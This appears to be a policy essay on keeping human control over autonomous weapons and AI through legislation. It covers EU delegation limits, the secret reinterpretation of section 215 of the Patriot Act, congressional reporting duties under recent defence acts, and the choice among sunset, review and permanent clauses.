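European Union law limits what the legislature may delegate. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) lets a law authorise the Commission to supplement or amend its "non-essential elements", but the essential elements must stay in the law. The treaty does not define "essential". In *Parliament v Council* (2012), the CJEU annulled rules for border patrols at sea that let guards stop, search and seize ships. The Council had adopted the rules under a power to add non-essential details, but the Court held that the legislature had to decide on the guards' powers because they involve political choices and can interfere so much with fundamental rights.

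By that reasoning, a list of decisions that only people may take looks essential, at least for decisions about arrests, benefits or credit. The Commission could probably still set details such as training requirements or a minimum time per case. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, roughly follows this division. It does not let the Commission amend Article 14, on human oversight, but does let it change the list of high-risk uses under certain conditions. If the Commission took hiring off that list, makers of hiring software would no longer have to design it for human oversight, even though the text of Article 14 would stay the same.

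Britain has no equivalent rule, so Parliament was free to let a minister define "meaningful human involvement". The EU rule limits only delegated powers, so courts, Commission guidelines and technical standards can still change what Article 14 requires in practice. The AI Act also excludes military systems.

### Bodies that interpret their own rules

American courts rarely interpret the rules on using force. A person who sues must first show a personal injury that a ruling could put right. The ten House members who sued over Libya could not do so. Relatives of the dead have also failed. In August 2012 an American drone strike in Yemen killed Salem and Waleed bin Ali Jaber, according to the family's lawsuit. In *Bin Ali Jaber v. United States* (2017), the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case as a political question, meaning one that the Constitution leaves to the president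 and Congress. Judge Janice Rogers Brown, who wrote the ruling, added a separate opinion that called congressional oversight "a joke" and asked who would check the president if judges would not.

Other obstacles would remain even if a judge were willing. The statute people normally use to challenge agency decisions excludes "military authority exercised in the field in time of war". The government can withhold evidence as a state secret. An internal instruction such as Directive 3000.09 ordinarily gives outsiders no right to sue over a breach.

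Judges have good reasons to stay out of targeting, since they know little about it and can't deliberate at the speed of a battle. But a court could interpret the word "judgment," and decide whether it requires an officer to look at each target, without second-guessing any particular strike. For now, the Pentagon's general counsel is in practice the highest legal authority below the president on what the phrase means.

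Legislators who do not want to involve the courts could appoint an independent reviewer instead. Britain has an Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, an outside lawyer with access to secret material who reports on how officials use the terrorism laws. The reviewer can't overturn the officials' interpretation of a law, but can tell Parliament about it. A similar reviewer for autonomous weapons would need access to operating procedures as well as legal opinions.

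AI companies have even more power over the rules they write for their own models, because they can freely amend them as well as interpret them. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, and uses to train its general-access Claude models, puts safety first when aims conflict. Safety here mainly means not undermining "appropriate" human oversight. Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 ranks human control above a model's capability and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revision to guide development from 2027. Publication lets outsiders compare versions, and a company may lose customers or staff over a change they dislike. But Anthropic could have fewer people check what its models do and still call the remaining oversight "appropriate",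 and an outsider who disagreed would usually have no way to contest it.

### The secret reading of "relevant"

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the September 2001 attacks, let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to order businesses to hand over records. From March 2006, the FBI had to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant to an authorized investigation". That May, the court accepted that this standard covered the call records of millions of people, nearly all of whom had no connection to terrorism. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The government argued that the whole collection was relevant, even if almost none of the individual records were, because analysts could find unknown contacts between terrorists only by searching all of it.

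This reading moved a decision from judges to the National Security Agency (NSA). Ordinarily, a judge would consider whether particular records bore on a particular investigation. Under the programme, judges approved the whole collection about every ninety days, and NSA officials decided which phone numbers to search. Only 22 officials could approve a number, and they approved fewer than 300 in 2012. The agency therefore exercised restraint, but the statute had given a court the job of checking relevance.

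More than a dozen judges renewed the programme over the next seven years. They heard only from the government, and until August 2013 none wrote a full opinion on why the statute allowed bulk collection. No telephone company challenged an order. Congress extended section 215 in 2010 and 2011, when the intelligence committees knew about the programme but many other members did not. In 2011 the administration prepared a classified paper for all members, but the House intelligence committee did not pass it on to the rest of the House. Senator Ron Wyden, who knew the details but could not reveal them, warned that Americans would be "stunned" when they learned how their government had interpreted the law.

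On 5 June 2013 the *Guardian* published one of the orders, which NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. The leak also made a lawsuit possible. That February, the Supreme Court had rejected a challenge to a different surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was intercepting their communications. The leaked order named a Verizon company whose customers included the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), so the ACLU could prove that the government had its records.

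In *ACLU v. Clapper* (May 2015), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, held that the programme exceeded what Congress had authorised. The court reasoned that the words "relevant to an authorized investigation" would limit nothing if every record counted as relevant because some record might one day prove useful. The government also argued that Congress had accepted its reading by extending the statute. The court disagreed, because many members of Congress and the public had not known about that reading. A critic could use the same argument against an armed force that claimed nobody had objected to its secret reading of "human judgment".

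Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act less than a month later. It kept the word "relevant" but required each application to use a "specific selection term", such as a person, an account or a device, and normally excluded terms as broad as a telephone company, a city or an area code. It also changed who hears about a reading and who can argue against it:

- When a case raises a new or significant question of interpretation, the surveillance court must appoint an independent lawyer to assist it, unless it finds this inappropriate.
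- The director of national intelligence must review every opinion containing a "significant construction or interpretation" of law, and publish as much of it as practicable. If national security prevents this, the government must publish a summary of the interpretation instead.

The duty to publish has worked, though slowly and incompletely. The government has released many opinions that it would once have kept secret, including some that embarrassed the FBI. An October 2018 opinion on the FBI's searches appeared a year later, and an April 2022 opinion took thirteen months. In 2024 Congress limited each review to 180 days.

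Redactions can also hide the practical effect of a published interpretation. In 2022 the surveillance court held that a company was not an "electronic communication service provider" and did not have to help with surveillance, and a higher court agreed in 2023. The published versions of the opinions concealed what kind of company it was. When Congress widened the definition in April 2024, the public had to rely on press reports that the dispute was about data centres.

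Outsiders cannot easily measure compliance, because they cannot count the opinions that officials decided were not "significant". The duty also applies only to court opinions, so an agency lawyer can interpret a statute in a secret memo without triggering it. Courts seldom rule on weapons, so a duty copied from the USA FREEDOM Act would lead to almost no disclosure in that field unless it also covered the Pentagon's own legal opinions.

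### What Congress hears about autonomous weapons

Pentagon officials disclose little about their weapon reviews, as DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported. But the U.S. Congress has since used three consecutive annual defence acts (NDAAs) to add duties to inform its defence committees. These duties are in the *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* (2023), the *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, and the *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*.

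| Defence act | What triggers the duty | What the committees receive |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | A modification of Directive 3000.09 | A briefing within 30 days on the change and the reasons for it |
| Fiscal 2025 | The end of each year from 2025 to 2029 | Lists of lethal autonomous weapons approved, waived, under review or not approved |
| Fiscal 2026 | A waiver under the directive | Written notice within 30 days, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration |

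Zaza Tsotniashvili told Small Wars Journal that directives can be "reinterpreted, waived or quietly revised" by the executive branch without asking Congress. The three acts now require the executive branch to report waivers and revisions to Congress, but not reinterpretations. If the general counsel advised that an officer who approves a square on a map has exercised an "appropriate" level of judgment, the directive's text wouldn't change, so nobody would have to brief Congress. A change in doctrine, such as the one in April 2026, doesn't have to be reported either.

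The fiscal 2024 provision also has a small gap because it covers changes only to "Directive 3000.09", while the two later acts also cover any successor. If the Pentagon cancelled the directive and issued another under a new number, a lawyer could argue that it had replaced the text, not modified it. The argument would be strained, but the words "or any successor document" would have ruled it out.

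The fiscal 2026 act adds legal reviews to the yearly lists, so the committees should learn which weapons are undergoing legal review, which failed one, and which had it waived. They won't necessarily learn what the lawyers thought "appropriate" meant, so Lawfare overstates the act's effect when it says the act gives Congress visibility into the department's legal analysis. The information about waivers is still valuable because the 2023 directive no longer rules out waiving the legal review.

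A 2017 law comes closer to covering legal opinions. It requires the president to notify Congress within 30 days of any change to the "legal and policy frameworks" for using military force, and to give the legal justification. A new reading of "human judgment" might count as such a change, but the administration first decides whether it does, so Congress may never hear of a reading the administration considers too minor to report.

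The lists leave out weapons that the directive exempts from senior review, and probably software that only recommends targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that Congress has not legislated on the department's use of AI models. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as part of a weapon system in its own right. If Congress adopted that definition, the committees would hear about the tools that now do much of the targeting work before a commander approves a strike.

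All these duties are to inform committees, not the public. The yearly lists must be unclassified, apart from an optional classified annex, but the act does not require anyone to publish them. If the Pentagon met the September 2026 deadline for updating the directive, the committees should have had a briefing by early October, even though the public has seen no new text. Allies have no right to information under these acts. Gallego asked in June whether the department had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory, but the department does not have to answer a senator's letter.

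The history of section 215 suggests that telling a few committees in secret is a weak safeguard. The intelligence committees knew about bulk collection for years, and Congress acted only after the public found out. Private notice can still help, because a committee can cut a programme's budget without explaining why, but outsiders can't tell how often that happens.

A better duty would apply whether or not the institution admitted that it had reinterpreted anything. Each year the Pentagon could give the committees a completed decision inventory for every autonomous weapon and targeting tool in use, and publish a version without the technical details. If the entry for "verify" changed from a person to a machine from one year to the next, readers would see the change, whatever the lawyers called it. Someone would also need to check the inventories against practice. The Senate committee's draft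 would help by setting up a collection of reports on failures and near misses. But the testing office that would check the systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

### Sunsets, reviews and permanent text

A sunset clause ends a provision on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause requires someone to re-examine the provision but leaves it in force. The safer choice depends mostly on what happens if nobody acts.

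| Design | If nobody acts |
|---|---|
| Permanent text | The standard continues, and so does any new reading of it |
| Scheduled review | The same, though someone has missed a deadline |
| Sunset on the standard | The human-control requirement ends |
| Sunset on a new reading | The reading ends and the older, stricter one returns |

Section 215 had a sunset clause, but it was of little use in 2011 because most legislators renewed the statute without knowing how it had been reinterpreted. By 2015 the new interpretation was public, so supporters of the programme had to negotiate before the 1 June deadline or lose the power entirely. In March 2020 the House, the Senate and the president could not agree, and section 215 expired. Civil liberties groups could accept this because the statute gave the government a power. If a human-control standard expired in a similar deadlock, the armed force would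 no longer be bound by it, so officials who found the standard inconvenient would only have to wait for it to expire.

The Pentagon has set expiry dates for its own policies. Under a 2012 template in the Department of Defense's *General changes to all standards*, a policy expired after ten years unless officials reissued it, cancelled it or certified it as current within five years. An instruction issued that September has such a clause (Department of Defense, 2012). The autonomous weapons directive came out two months later, but its May 2017 amended version has no expiry date and asks officials only to review its guidance "as necessary". Under the template, the directive would have expired on 21 November 2022, two months before it was replaced, unless officials had certified it in time.

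Defenders of permanent text point to that kind of gap. They can add that supporters of a standard would have to win every renewal, since a single loss would end it. Unlike most campaigners, companies and armed forces can afford to keep lobbying. Legislators also tend to renew expiring laws hurriedly and without much thought.

A sunset deadline can give the legislature an occasion to correct outdated numbers before officers start working around them. It can also make an institution that needs a renewal explain how it has used the text, but only if the institution would lose something when the text expired.

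Scheduled review avoids the gap and keeps the text up to date if the reviewer is independent. The Pentagon itself will conduct the new annual review of Directive 3000.09, so that review is not independent. The review could still tighten the standard, for instance by extending it to targeting software, as CSIS proposes.

For most human-control standards, the best combination is probably to make the reserved decisions permanent, review the numbers on a schedule, and attach the sunset to readings that reduce the human role. The sample clause on planned strikes could end like this:

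> If a new reading of this clause lets software take a step that an officer took before, the reading has no effect until the department publishes it. The reading lapses after two years unless Congress confirms it by law.

Making the reading lapse by default also avoids a problem under the US Constitution. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one house of Congress cancel an executive decision. A committee's veto over Pentagon readings would probably fail for the same reason. If readings expire by default, no veto is needed, and Congress would confirm the ones it wants to keep through an ordinary statute.

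The arrangement has drawbacks. Congress might let a sensible reading lapse because it was busy, and officers would have to return to a slower procedure in the middle of a campaign. The exception for intercepting incoming munitions would cover only some of the most dangerous cases. Publication would also reveal something to an enemy about how American weapons work, so the department would want to publish a summary, which can leave out the detail that matters, as the surveillance court's redacted opinions did.

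The department could also claim that its reading was not new. To make that harder, Congress could require a public inventory of who or what takes each step on the day the clause takes effect, and treat any later transfer of a step from a person to software as a new reading unless the department proves otherwise.
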